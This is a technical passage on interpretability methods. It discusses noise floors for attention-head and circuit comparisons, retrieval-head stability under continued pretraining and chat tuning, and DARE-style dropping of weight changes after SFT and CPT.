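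Repeated runs with different random seeds are needed to measure how the result varies between training runs, because resampling prompts can't show this. The seeds change the order of the data and, in CPT, possibly the choice of documents. With five CPT runs and five SFT runs, and a standard deviation of 0.05 among runs of each kind, a 95% interval for the difference of 0.26 is about 0.19 to 0.33. With three runs of each and a standard deviation of 0.2, the interval is about −0.19 to 0.71, so the data wouldn't show which kind of training shifts heads more. These intervals account only for variation between runs, so a full analysis would resample runs and prompts together.

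Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how much attention heads vary between random seeds when models train from scratch. They trained up to 50 copies each of small models with 2 to 8 layers, and five copies of each version of GPT-2 small. They compared attention weights over 100 prompts to match each head to the most similar head in the same layer of another copy. In one 8-layer model, the average cosine similarity of the best matches was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and longer prompts increased the instability.

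The preprint's crucial heads are also mostly in the middle layers, but these results probably overstate the problem for CPT and SFT. Bali and colleagues' copies each started from different random weights, whereas further-trained models start from the same base, so head 9 in layer 15 starts as the same head in every run. Their matching method is still useful, because a function can move to another head during training. If overlap by position falls but most heads still have a close match elsewhere in the layer, training may have moved functions rather than removed them. This comparison needs its own noise floor, because the best of 32 candidates will always look like a closer match than a typical pair.

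Some drift also happens in ordinary pretraining. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-weight model with 144 heads and selected the 36 whose attention patterns varied least between inputs. Of the 36 heads selected a quarter of the way through training, 30 or 31 were selected again at the halfway point, about 0.6 billion tokens later, compared with 9 expected by chance. This overlap gives a Jaccard index of 0.71 to 0.76. The heads were selected for how fixed their attention was, not their importance to a task, and the model was still early in its training. Even so, an index of 0.7 after CPT could result from additional training alone.

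### How stable patching results have proved

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, made the most direct attempt to measure the noise floor. They used three standard tasks:

- Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete a year with a later one.
- Indirect object identification (IOI), in which it has to finish a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary".
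- Subject-verb agreement (SVA), in which it has to choose a singular or plural verb.

To find circuits, they used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), the better of the two fast methods that Hanna and colleagues compared. Exact patching needs a separate run for every edge. Plain EAP instead multiplies the change in an edge's activity by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a small change. This fails if the gradient is near zero at the starting point, so EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts.

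Méloux and colleagues repeated the circuit search on 100 bootstrap samples, on new datasets from the same generators, and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits found in the same model. The models include the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model.

| Task and model | Bootstrap samples | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
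| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SVA, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| SVA, Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| SVA, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |

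The bootstrap average is 0.56, which for sets of 51 would mean sharing about 37, so SFT's 40 in the invented example would be within the noise. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index over at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8, which would mean sharing about 45 of 51.

They concluded that instruction tuning doesn't significantly change stability. The differences between base and instruct models go in both directions, but some are large. The index for paraphrases of Greater-Than is 0.64 in the base model and 0.85 in the instruct model. A noise floor measured only in the base model could therefore be wrong for a model that has been trained further.

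The noise floor for heads would plausibly be better than 0.56, partly because many of the circuits in the Llama models were tiny. On IOI, the instruct model's circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, depending on the settings, and replacing one edge out of seven reduces the index to 0.75. Oddly, Llama-3.2-1B's IOI circuits also failed to reproduce the model's answer 66% of the time with bootstrap samples, but only about 15% of the time with new datasets or paraphrases. Resampling alone seems unlikely to explain this gap, so the conditions may have differed in other ways.

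In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that an edge's exact effect varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean, while the standard deviation of the fast estimates was often larger than their mean. If a head's effect in path patching also varied by half its mean, averaging over 139 words would give a standard error of about 4% of the mean. A head with a true importance of 1.2% would then reliably score above the preprint's threshold, but one at 1.02% could fall below it by chance. Most of the noise in a head-level comparison could therefore come from heads close to the threshold.

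Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the noise from resampling by improving the estimate. EAP-IG weights the gradient at each step equally, while their method, CEAP, weights it by how much the edge's activity changes in that step. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models. CEAP's Jaccard indices were at least as high as EAP-IG's, and the two methods' circuits reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well.

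The wording of the prompts was a bigger problem. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 SVA prompts in GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups of templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. The high indices for paraphrases in the table may not contradict this, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase SVA prompts and averaged the importance scores over a dataset before selecting a circuit. Averaging can hide differences in the edges that individual prompts use.

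In translation, a shift measured with one template may not hold for another. A model trained on prompt-answer pairs may have learned to treat prompts in that format differently from a bare "English: cloud - 中文:". Its heads could then look unchanged on the bare prompt but very different on the training format.

Patching results also depend on how the contrasting prompt is made. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares swapping a key word for a similar one with adding random noise to the word's representation. To avoid judging by eye, the paper counts a head as detected if its effect is more than two standard deviations from the average. On IOI, the two methods detected different heads. Noise also made a head that earlier work had found helpful appear harmful, probably because it disrupted the head's normal behaviour. The paper recommends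 word swaps because they produce ordinary prompts.

The results also depended on which words were replaced. When the second mention of the subject ("John") was replaced, the tests missed most of the three heads that copy the correct name to the output. When the first two names were replaced, almost every technique found all three. These experiments compared methods within one model, but the same problem arises when comparing models. If training changes how a model responds to unusual inputs, noise-based patching could show a shift in heads that does not occur on normal text.

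### Traps in comparing two models

A fixed threshold makes the number of crucial heads depend on the model. Suppose 40 heads exceed 1% in the base model and 80 do after CPT. The Jaccard index is then at most 0.5, even if all 40 are among the 80. Zhang and Nanda's two-standard-deviation rule avoids a fixed percentage, but one very strong new head can raise the standard deviation enough to drop others from the set. Taking the top $k$ keeps the sets the same size, but includes weak heads if fewer than $k$ matter.

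The logit difference (LD), the correct answer's logit minus that of a specific wrong answer, avoids the problem of logits that shift during training. Zhang and Nanda recommend this measure. They patch from the clean prompt into the contrasting one and compute

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{contrast}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{contrast}}},$$

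which is 0 if patching has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the original result. Even multiplying all the logits by the same factor leaves this unchanged.

For translation, the choice of wrong answer determines whether the test measures meaning or language. If the contrasting prompt replaces "cloud" with "flower", the natural wrong answer is the Chinese word for flower, which tests meaning. If it asks for French instead of Chinese, the natural wrong answer is the French word for cloud, which tests language. The preprint's "Nothing" prompt has no obvious wrong answer. The normalised score is a share of the total effect, so it can fall because other heads got stronger. The unnormalised difference should therefore be reported too.

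Probability is a worse metric than logit difference for finding heads that lower the correct answer's score. In one of Zhang and Nanda's IOI tests, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 on the contrasting prompts, so patching couldn't lower it by more than 0.03. A head known to lower the correct name's score had an effect of −0.022, too small to be detected using probability, but it was detected using logit difference. If training makes a model more or less confident, it also changes how much such heads can lower the probability, and therefore how easily they can be detected with it.

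Filtering prompts creates a different bias. Zhang and colleagues kept only the words that a model translated correctly. If the words are filtered separately for each model, a CPT model that has learned more Chinese will be tested on more words, including harder ones, and its heads may seem to have shifted only because the words differ. Testing only the words that every model gets right removes this bias but leaves out words that some models learned in training and others did not. Results for both the shared words and the full list are worth reporting.

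Self-repair, in which later components compensate for a disabled one, can also hide a head's importance. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer, another compensated. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes part of the mechanism in GPT-2 small. When the three heads that copy the correct name were disabled, two heads that normally lower that name's score accounted for 39% of the repair. Other heads compensated in a different way.

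Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair of single heads across several families of models. It was incomplete and varied widely from token to token, sometimes more than making up for the original effect. Possibly 30% of it came from the last rescaling step before the logits. Let $S_{\mathrm{f}}$ be the scaling factor by which that step divides the residual stream, $S_{\mathrm{f}}'$ the factor after a head is replaced, and $\Delta \mathrm{DE}$ the change in the head's direct effect on the correct token. If no other component reacts, the logit changes by

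$$\Delta \mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S_{\mathrm{f}}}{S_{\mathrm{f}}'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S_{\mathrm{f}}}{S_{\mathrm{f}}'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE}.$$

Replacing a useful head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the ratio is 1.02, the correct token's logit is 20 (with the average over all tokens set to zero), and replacing the head removes a direct effect of 0.5. The rescaling adds 0.40 to the logit, and the lost direct effect, also rescaled, subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.11, or 0.55%. If training makes the model less confident and the logit drops to 12, the same replacement lowers it by 0.27, or 2.25%. The preprint's rule now classifies the head as crucial, although its direct effect is the same.

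The preprint's form of path patching holds the other heads fixed, so they can't compensate, but the MLP layers and the final rescaling still can, so redundancy can still distort the scores. Suppose an MLP neuron becomes fully active if either of two heads signals that the target language is Chinese. Replacing one head changes nothing, because the other is enough to activate the neuron. If training disables one head, the other's importance score jumps from zero to the neuron's full effect, even though that other head behaves as it did before.

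As this example shows, the effects of single heads don't simply add up. Zhang and Nanda found something similar for MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, where patching 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring layers together had a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. Li and colleagues also found that one score best predicted the immediate harm from fixing a single head's attention pattern, but using another score to choose a group of heads to fix gave better results after further training.

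A comparison should therefore include tests on groups of heads. Hanna and colleagues tested whether a circuit found for one task also worked for another. They replaced the activity of every edge outside the circuit with its activity from a contrasting prompt, then measured how much of the model's normal performance remained. The circuits for capitals and for word categories (such as diamonds being gems) had a Jaccard index of 0.58 for their heads and MLP layers, but the category circuit preserved 61% of the performance on capitals, while the capital circuit preserved only 20% of the performance on categories. The circuits for two versions of the Greater-Than task had a similar index, 0.64, and each worked well on the other version. A moderate overlap is therefore weak evidence about whether two circuits do the same job.

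A researcher could run the same test between models by leaving only the base model's important heads and the MLP layers intact in the CPT model, then measuring how much of its translation ability remains. If the base model's heads work as well as a set found in the CPT model itself, a low overlap between the two sets would mainly mean that the CPT model has several interchangeable sets of heads.

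### A design that separates the causes

In the translation study, the CPT run used many more tokens than the other run, so even a precise measurement of the two models couldn't show that the kind of training caused the difference. To separate these factors, researchers would need to train the same base model on documents and on pairs, each with both a small and a large number of tokens (for example, 20 million and 1 billion).

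The invented shifts below show two possible outcomes.

| Training run | Shift if the budget is the cause | Shift if the form of the data is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, small budget | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Documents, large budget | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Pairs, small budget | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Pairs, large budget | 0.33 | 0.08 |

The translation study covers only documents with a large budget and pairs with a small one, so its results would look the same whether the kind of training or the budget caused the larger shift. Separating the two explanations requires the missing runs, documents with a small budget and pairs with a large one. The two factors might also interact, with documents producing a larger shift only when the budget is large.

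The documents and the instruction-answer pairs should have the same content. OSCAR web pages and human translations differ in much more than format, so the main comparison could use the same translated sentences for both, written as running text in the documents and as instructions with answers in the pairs. A separate run on web pages would then show the effect of content. The loss also differs, so researchers could train on the pairs once with the loss on all tokens and once with the loss on answers alone, which would separate the effect of the loss from that of the format. For the answers-only run, they should report both the total number of tokens and the number that count toward the loss.

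All four runs should use the same optimiser, batch size, peak learning rate and schedule, so that runs with equal budgets make the same number of updates of comparable size. Even with equal settings, one run may change the model more than another. Pairs with a repetitive format might produce small gradients once the model has learned the format, while it keeps learning new words from documents. The document run could then shift more heads only because it changed the model more.

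To check this, researchers can save checkpoints during each run and compare those whose outputs differ from the base model's by the same amount. A suitable measure over $n$ tokens of held-out text is the average KL divergence,

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\mathrm{trained}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big).$$

SFT might change a model's answers to translation prompts a lot but barely change its predictions on ordinary web text, and CPT could do the opposite. It would therefore be best to match the checkpoints separately on each kind of text. Matching them by the size of the weight changes is a poor substitute, since large changes to a head can be irrelevant to the task.

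Continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning can be compared at equal learning rate and budget, or at equal divergence from the original model's outputs. The first comparison measures the full effect of the data's form, including how far it moves the model's outputs. The second tests whether training on documents changes more heads for the same change in output. Continued pretraining could shift heads more in the first comparison but not in the second.

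The tests should cover several tasks, including translation from and into English, since the two directions rely on language heads to different degrees. Testing an unrelated task, such as subject-verb agreement, would show whether the shift is specific to translation. If the heads for that task shifted just as much, a general reorganisation would be the more likely explanation. Another useful control is to train on more of the original pretraining data with the same large training budget, which would measure the drift from additional training alone. The OLMo models would suit this control because their pretraining data are public.

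Five seeds for each of the four main training runs would give 20 trained models to test, plus the base model. Patching 1,024 heads on 139 words takes about 142,000 very short forward passes per model and task, which is little compute compared with training on 1 billion tokens. Most of the compute would go to repeating the large training runs, and using a smaller model would reduce it.

The claim that CPT shifts heads more because of the kind of data would be well supported if documents moved the heads more than pairs did at both budgets and the intervals for the difference excluded zero. If the difference disappeared at equal divergence, the form of the data would still matter, but probably through how much it changes the model overall. If the difference disappeared at equal budgets, the amount of training would better explain the contrast in the heatmaps.

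## Retrieval heads after long-context training and chat tuning

To let a model handle longer inputs, developers continue its next-token pretraining on longer sequences. This seems to leave the important heads in place. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, reported that retrieval heads, which copy information out of a long text, were largely the same before and after this training, and also after chat tuning.

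### Scoring a head by what it copies

The score comes from the needle-in-a-haystack test. A researcher hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. As the model writes its answer, Wu and colleagues check which input position each head attends to most. A head copies a token if that position is inside the needle and holds the same token that the model is writing. With $k$ for the needle's tokens and $g_h$ for the tokens that head $h$ copies, the score on one test is

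$$\mathrm{score}_h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

Suppose the needle is "Maria hid the spare key under a flowerpot", with one token per word. When the model writes "key", a head attends most to "key" in the needle, so this token counts as copied. The head attends most to "under" when the model writes "flowerpot", so "flowerpot" doesn't count. If the head copies only "Maria", "spare", "key" and "under", its score is 4/8, or 0.5.

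Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average was at least 0.1. About 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, while 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. The threshold is a matter of choice, and Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used 0.05 for Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models after pilot experiments. The meaning of the term also varies. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) uses "retrieval head" for a head whose output decodes to the correct answer, regardless of where the head attends.

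A high score shows where a head attends, but not whether the model needs it, so Wu and colleagues tested this by disabling heads. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model they tested below 50 out of 100 on the needle test, while disabling random heads lowered scores much less. In Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, disabling retrieval heads also lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%, but hardly affected scores on questions the model answered from memory. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, found a larger difference in OLMo-2-7B, where disabling 87 retrieval heads cut accuracy on the needle test from 100% to zero and disabling 87 random heads had no effect.

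Different scores select different heads. Bayram compared a quick detector, which checks attention only at the position where the answer begins, with a stricter copying score. The two sets had a Jaccard index of 0.47 in OLMo-2-7B and only 0.22 in Qwen2.5-7B. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) introduces another selection method. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, disabling the 32 heads this method ranked highest caused almost complete failure on the needle test, while disabling the 32 heads with the highest copying scores did much less harm. Only eight heads were in both sets. So even if the copying scores stay the same through further training, some of the heads that matter most for retrieval may have changed.

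Averaging also hides some variation. According to *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026), the heads that do the copying change from one generated token to the next, and other heads can't take over if the active ones are disabled.

### Base models and their relatives

Wu and colleagues compared these base models with models derived from them:

| Base model | Derived model | Further training |
|---|---|---|
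| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-80K | long-context CPT |
| Yi-6B | Yi-6B-200K | long-context CPT |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | SFT and RLHF |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | SFT and RLHF |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 | probably expansion into a mixture of experts |

RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A mixture of experts has several alternative MLP blocks in each layer and uses only some of them for each token.

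The Pearson correlation between the head scores of a base model and those of other models in its family was above 0.8, compared with below 0.1 for models from different families. The comparison across families is a weak baseline, because heads with the same number don't correspond between separately pretrained models. A better baseline would be the correlation between two measurements of the same model, which would probably be high, since Wu and colleagues say that the average scores stabilize after a few samples.

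A correlation of 0.8 is also consistent with a fair amount of change. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,024 heads score 0.5 and the rest score zero, and training replaces nine of the 50 with nine others. The correlation is then 0.81, although nearly a fifth of the retrieval heads are new. Real scores vary more, so the same correlation could correspond to more or fewer replacements.

The correlation was above 0.8 after both CPT and chat tuning, so the results don't show a contrast between them. They also don't isolate the effect of SFT, because both chat models also had RLHF. But if the scores changed little over SFT and RLHF together, SFT alone probably didn't change them much either, unless RLHF reversed its effects.

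### Retests during continued pretraining

Later studies mostly support the finding for CPT. The largest is Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*. They trained Hunyuan-A13B, a Tencent model with 80 billion weights, on 200 billion more tokens to extend its context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. They then compared the 30 heads with the highest retrieval scores at successive checkpoints:

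| CPT tokens | Top-30 heads shared | Spearman correlation, all heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 billion | 24 | 0.73 |
| 20 to 50 billion | 29 | 0.92 |
| 50 to 100 billion | 28 | 0.92 |
| 100 to 150 billion | 28 | 0.88 |
| 150 to 200 billion | 28 | 0.89 |

Six of the top 30 heads changed in the first 20 billion tokens, compared with one or two in each of the later, longer intervals, so the early change is probably more than noise. Some of it may come from a new setting rather than from the new data. For the CPT run, the developers quadrupled the base of the model's rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates query and key vectors according to their position in the text. Changing the base directly affects where heads attend.

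The table compares only neighbouring checkpoints, so anywhere from 17 to all 30 of the original heads could remain at the end. The minimum of 17 assumes that every replacement was permanent. Over the same period, the retrieval heads' scores rose and more heads passed the threshold. Liang and colleagues concluded that pretraining largely determines which heads retrieve, and that continued pretraining mainly strengthens them.

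The updates in this run were small, even though it used 200 billion tokens. With 16 million tokens per batch, it took about 12,500 steps at a constant learning rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the learning rates summed over all steps come to about 0.15. The sum for Olmo 3 7B's midtraining was about 4.9, more than 30 times as large. The heads might have changed more with a higher learning rate.

Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, measured heads directly before and after CPT, and repeated their training runs. They pretrained nine models with 0.6 billion weights, three for each of three head widths, on 100 billion tokens. They then trained each on another 8 billion tokens in sequences of about 262,000. Before CPT, the nine models had 52 retrieval heads in total. Afterwards, 51 of these still passed the threshold, along with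 14 new ones. (The pretrained models had only seen sequences of 4,096 tokens, so Tokui and colleagues sharpened their attention at test time to help them with longer texts.)

They also repeated the CPT runs with the query, key, value and output matrices of every head frozen. Of the 65 retrieval heads found after ordinary CPT, 60 also appeared in the frozen runs, so at least nine of the 14 new heads don't depend on changes to any attention matrix. In those runs, their attention changed because training altered their inputs or the small scaling factors that remained trainable inside the attention blocks.

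Retrieval scores can also stop changing while the model is still improving. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked ten retrieval heads in a 1.22-billion-weight model over about 100 billion tokens of CPT. The heads' average score rose quickly but levelled off after about 25 billion tokens, while performance on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, kept improving to the end of the run. The later gains must have come from changes that the score doesn't measure, in these heads or elsewhere. Qiao and colleagues chose the ten heads after about 4 billion tokens of CPT, so we can't tell from their results whether the set of retrieval heads changed at the very start, when Hunyuan-A13B's changed most.

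### Retests after fine-tuning

The evidence on SFT is less direct. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 on real or synthetic examples of long-context tasks. In their main experiments they trained only the attention heads. For questions that require linking three facts, Llama-3 had 129 heads with a retrieval score above zero after training on real data, 112 after training on realistic synthetic data, and 74 after training on purely symbolic data. But they tested each model on the kind of data it had trained on, so the difference may come partly from the test texts. They also compared the fine-tuned models with each other rather than with the model before fine-tuning.

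A causal experiment in the same paper is more informative. On questions about a collection of documents, Llama-3 reached an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 0.82 after training on real data and 0.48 after training on symbolic data. Zhao and colleagues patched 71 heads that had positive scores in both models, replacing their activity in the weaker model with their activity in the stronger one. This raised F1 to 0.73, while patching 71 random heads raised it only to 0.50. The gain was smaller for most other datasets, and sometimes patching made the model worse. But in this case the two models used many of the same heads, and those heads passed on much more useful information in the stronger model, a difference that would be missed by comparing only which heads pass a threshold.

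*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the causal effects of attention heads in the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions. The late heads, which retrieve the answer, hardly differed between the models. Regressing their effects in the instruct model on those in the base model gave a slope of 1.01, and the ten strongest had average effects of 0.118 and 0.117 in the two models. For the early heads, which respond to an opinion inserted in the prompt, the slope was 1.33. The ten strongest early heads in the instruct model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The slope is a more reliable measure of the change, because selecting heads that are strong in the instruct model exaggerates the gap.

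Chat tuning therefore seems to have strengthened one group of heads and left another almost unchanged. The study identified both groups by patching, so they may not be retrieval heads as Wu and colleagues define them. A training stage after SFT could also have caused the stronger response to opinions.

### Why translation heads could still move

Stable retrieval heads are consistent with the translation result. Models learn to copy during pretraining because names and phrases recur in almost any document, so a base model has little left to learn about copying except how to do it over longer distances. Llama-2-7B's pretraining text was mostly English, so the model probably had much more to learn about producing Chinese.

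The studies also used different CPT data. Tokui and colleagues used the same broad mixture of web text, code and instruction data for pretraining and CPT, and mainly changed the sequence length. In Liang and colleagues' study, a quarter of the data followed the original pretraining distribution. The translation study used OSCAR's multilingual web text, which may have done more to reorganise the heads that control the model's output language.

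The two measures also respond to different changes. The retrieval score depends on where a head attends, which its query and key matrices control. If training changes only the value and output matrices, the head may pass on quite different information while its score stays the same. Path patching would probably detect that change, but its result can also change when the head itself is unchanged.

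The heads may even have changed by similar amounts in the two studies. Zhang and colleagues judged their heatmaps by eye, while Wu and colleagues calculated correlations. Nine new bright squares among 50 could easily look like a significant shift, yet the correlation in the example above was 0.81.

Both studies start from Llama-2-7B, so researchers could test this directly by measuring both kinds of head in the same models, applying the retrieval score and path patching to the base model, Llama-2-7B-80K and the model trained on OSCAR. If the set of translation heads changed only in the OSCAR model and the set of retrieval heads changed in neither trained model, the training data and the task would be the likely explanation. If path patching showed large changes in both trained models while the retrieval scores stayed stable, the studies' results would probably differ because of the task or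 the measure. Also applying path patching to a copying task would help distinguish between those two explanations.

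## How large the weight changes are and how many can be discarded

Unlike path patching and retrieval scores, subtracting a base model's weights from a trained model's doesn't depend on the choice of prompts. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared SFT with CPT this way in *Language Models are Super Mario*. SFT typically changed a weight by less than 0.002, and they could discard 90% of these changes at random, sometimes 99%, with little loss of performance. In a model that had also gone through CPT, the changes reached about 0.03, and discarding 10% of them left the model unable to write working code. This comparison doesn't show that the kind of training caused the difference in size.

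### Dropping changes at random

DARE ("drop and rescale") sets each weight change to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the remaining changes by $1/(1-p)$. At $p = 0.9$, about one in ten changes remains, and each is multiplied by 10. Adding these rescaled changes to the base model gives a working model without retraining.

To see why this can work, take one output of a weight matrix, with inputs $x_j$, base weights $w_j$ and changes $\delta_j$. Let $m_j$ be 1 if the change survives and 0 if it doesn't. The output becomes

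$$\hat{h} = \sum_j \Big(w_j + \frac{m_j}{1-p}\,\delta_j\Big)x_j .$$

The average of $m_j$ is $1-p$, so the factor $m_j/(1-p)$ has an average of 1, and the expected output is the same as with all the changes in place. The variance of $m_j$ is $p(1-p)$. Dividing by $(1-p)^2$ gives the factor a variance of $p/(1-p)$, and because the drops are independent, the variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{h}) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j \delta_j^2 x_j^2 .$$

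Yu and colleagues' proof covers only the average output, but the variance explains when the method fails. Suppose an output has 4,096 inputs of size 1 and the fraction of changes dropped is $p = 0.9$. If every change is 0.002, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{9 \times 4096 \times 0.002^2}$, or about 0.38. If every change is 0.03, it is about 5.8. Even at $p = 0.1$, the larger changes give a standard deviation of 0.64, so dropping 10% of them adds more noise than dropping 90% of the smaller ones.

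Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, proved a bound on the error that depends on the same sum. For $p$ above one half, it simplifies to

$$|\hat{h} - h| \le \sqrt{2\ln(2/\gamma)}\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{h})}$$

with probability at least $1-\gamma$. At least 95% of the time, the error is therefore within 2.7 standard deviations, or about 1.0 for the small changes and 15.6 for the large ones.

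The noise can easily be larger than the contribution of the changes themselves. If the products $\delta_j x_j$ have random signs, 4,096 changes of 0.002 add only about 0.13 to the output, and the same number of changes of 0.03 add about 1.9. In both cases the contribution is a third of the noise, so dropping adds no more noise relative to the contribution when the changes are large. But large changes produce more noise relative to the base model's part of the output, which DARE leaves alone. If that part is about 2, the noise of 0.38 from the small changes is a modest disturbance, while the noise of 5.8 from the large ones is almost three times the base model's part.

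The trained behaviour can survive noise larger than the contribution because later layers combine many outputs. Training changes those outputs in a coordinated way, whereas the errors from dropping are independent and partly cancel. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) makes a similar argument about the loss, which should stay about the same because random errors average out over so many weights. This holds only for small changes, since the loss also curves. The curvature adds roughly

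$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k H_{kk}\,\delta_k^2$$

to the expected loss, where $H_{kk}$ is the curvature along weight $k$. With the same curvature, changes 15 times as large cost 225 times as much.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of rescaling by dropping 90% of the weight changes in WizardMath-7B, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics, and comparing its internal vectors with the original ones. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.95 in every layer with rescaling, but fell to about 0.68 without it.

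### The measured changes

Yu and colleagues sampled a tenth of the weight changes in several models with 13 billion weights. The table gives the range containing the middle 80% of the sampled changes.

| Trained model | Subtracted model | Training in between | Middle 80% of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b-code-alpaca | Llama-2-13B | SFT on code | ±0.00003 |
| WizardCoder-Python-13B | Code Llama-13B-Python | SFT on code | ±0.00018 |
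| WizardMath-13B | Llama-2-13B | SFT on mathematics | ±0.0006 |
| WizardLM-13B | Llama-2-13B | SFT on general instructions | ±0.0016 |
| WizardCoder-Python-13B | Llama-2-13B | CPT on code, then SFT | ±0.038 |

The figures of 0.002 and 0.03 therefore summarize typical changes fairly well, but some weights changed by much more. WizardLM-13B's largest change was 0.048, and the largest in the last row was 2.4. The deciles in the last row closely match a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03.

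Most of the SFT models tolerated a drop rate of 90%, and larger models generally tolerated more. WizardMath-70B still performed well with 99% of its weight changes dropped, while the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights failed at that rate. But even at 90%, WizardLM-70B's score for following instructions fell sharply. Yu and colleagues thought this might be because the task depends on more of the changes working together.

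Deng and colleagues give exact scores for smaller models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The scores in the last column come from the best of four methods for choosing a smaller rescaling factor.

| Model | No changes dropped | 95% dropped | 99% dropped | 99% dropped, smaller factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-7B | 65.5 | 58.2 | 0 | 34.9 |
| WizardMath-7B | 54.9 | 47.1 | 0 | 35.6 |
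| Abel-7B | 58.3 | 37.3 | 0 | 21.3 |
| MetaMath-Qwen2-0.5B | 42.0 | 0 | 0 | 19.2 |

All four had only small changes compared with the code model, so there is a limit to how many SFT changes can be dropped. The smaller factor helps because it reduces the noise, but it also weakens the changes on average. In BERT, an older and much smaller model, the best factor at a drop rate of 99% was around 56 for one task and 30 for another, instead of the 100 that keeps the average unchanged.

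### Size or kind of training

The evidence on CPT in *Language Models are Super Mario* comes from a single model, WizardCoder-Python-13B. It started from a version of Code Llama, which Meta had produced by training Llama 2 on 500 billion more tokens of code-related data. Yu and colleagues measured WizardCoder's weight changes relative to both Code Llama and Llama 2. The changes were tiny relative to Code Llama, and DARE worked on them. But dropping just 10% of the changes relative to Llama 2 reduced the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 63.4 to zero.

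The changes that DARE couldn't handle therefore include SFT as well as CPT. This hardly affects the size comparison, because the SFT changes are only about 1/200 as large, so nearly all of the difference from Llama 2 must come from CPT. But without matched training budgets, we can't attribute the gap to the kind of training. Code Llama's CPT also used 500 times as many tokens as the CPT in the translation study, so the weight changes in that study may have been much smaller than 0.03.

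SFT runs also differ greatly from one another. WizardLM-13B and Llama-2-13b-code-alpaca both started from Llama-2-13B, but at the edge of the middle 80%, WizardLM-13B's changes are about 50 times as large. That ratio is bigger than the 24 between the code model and WizardLM-13B. Data, learning rate and length of training can therefore make a very large difference even when the kind of training is the same.

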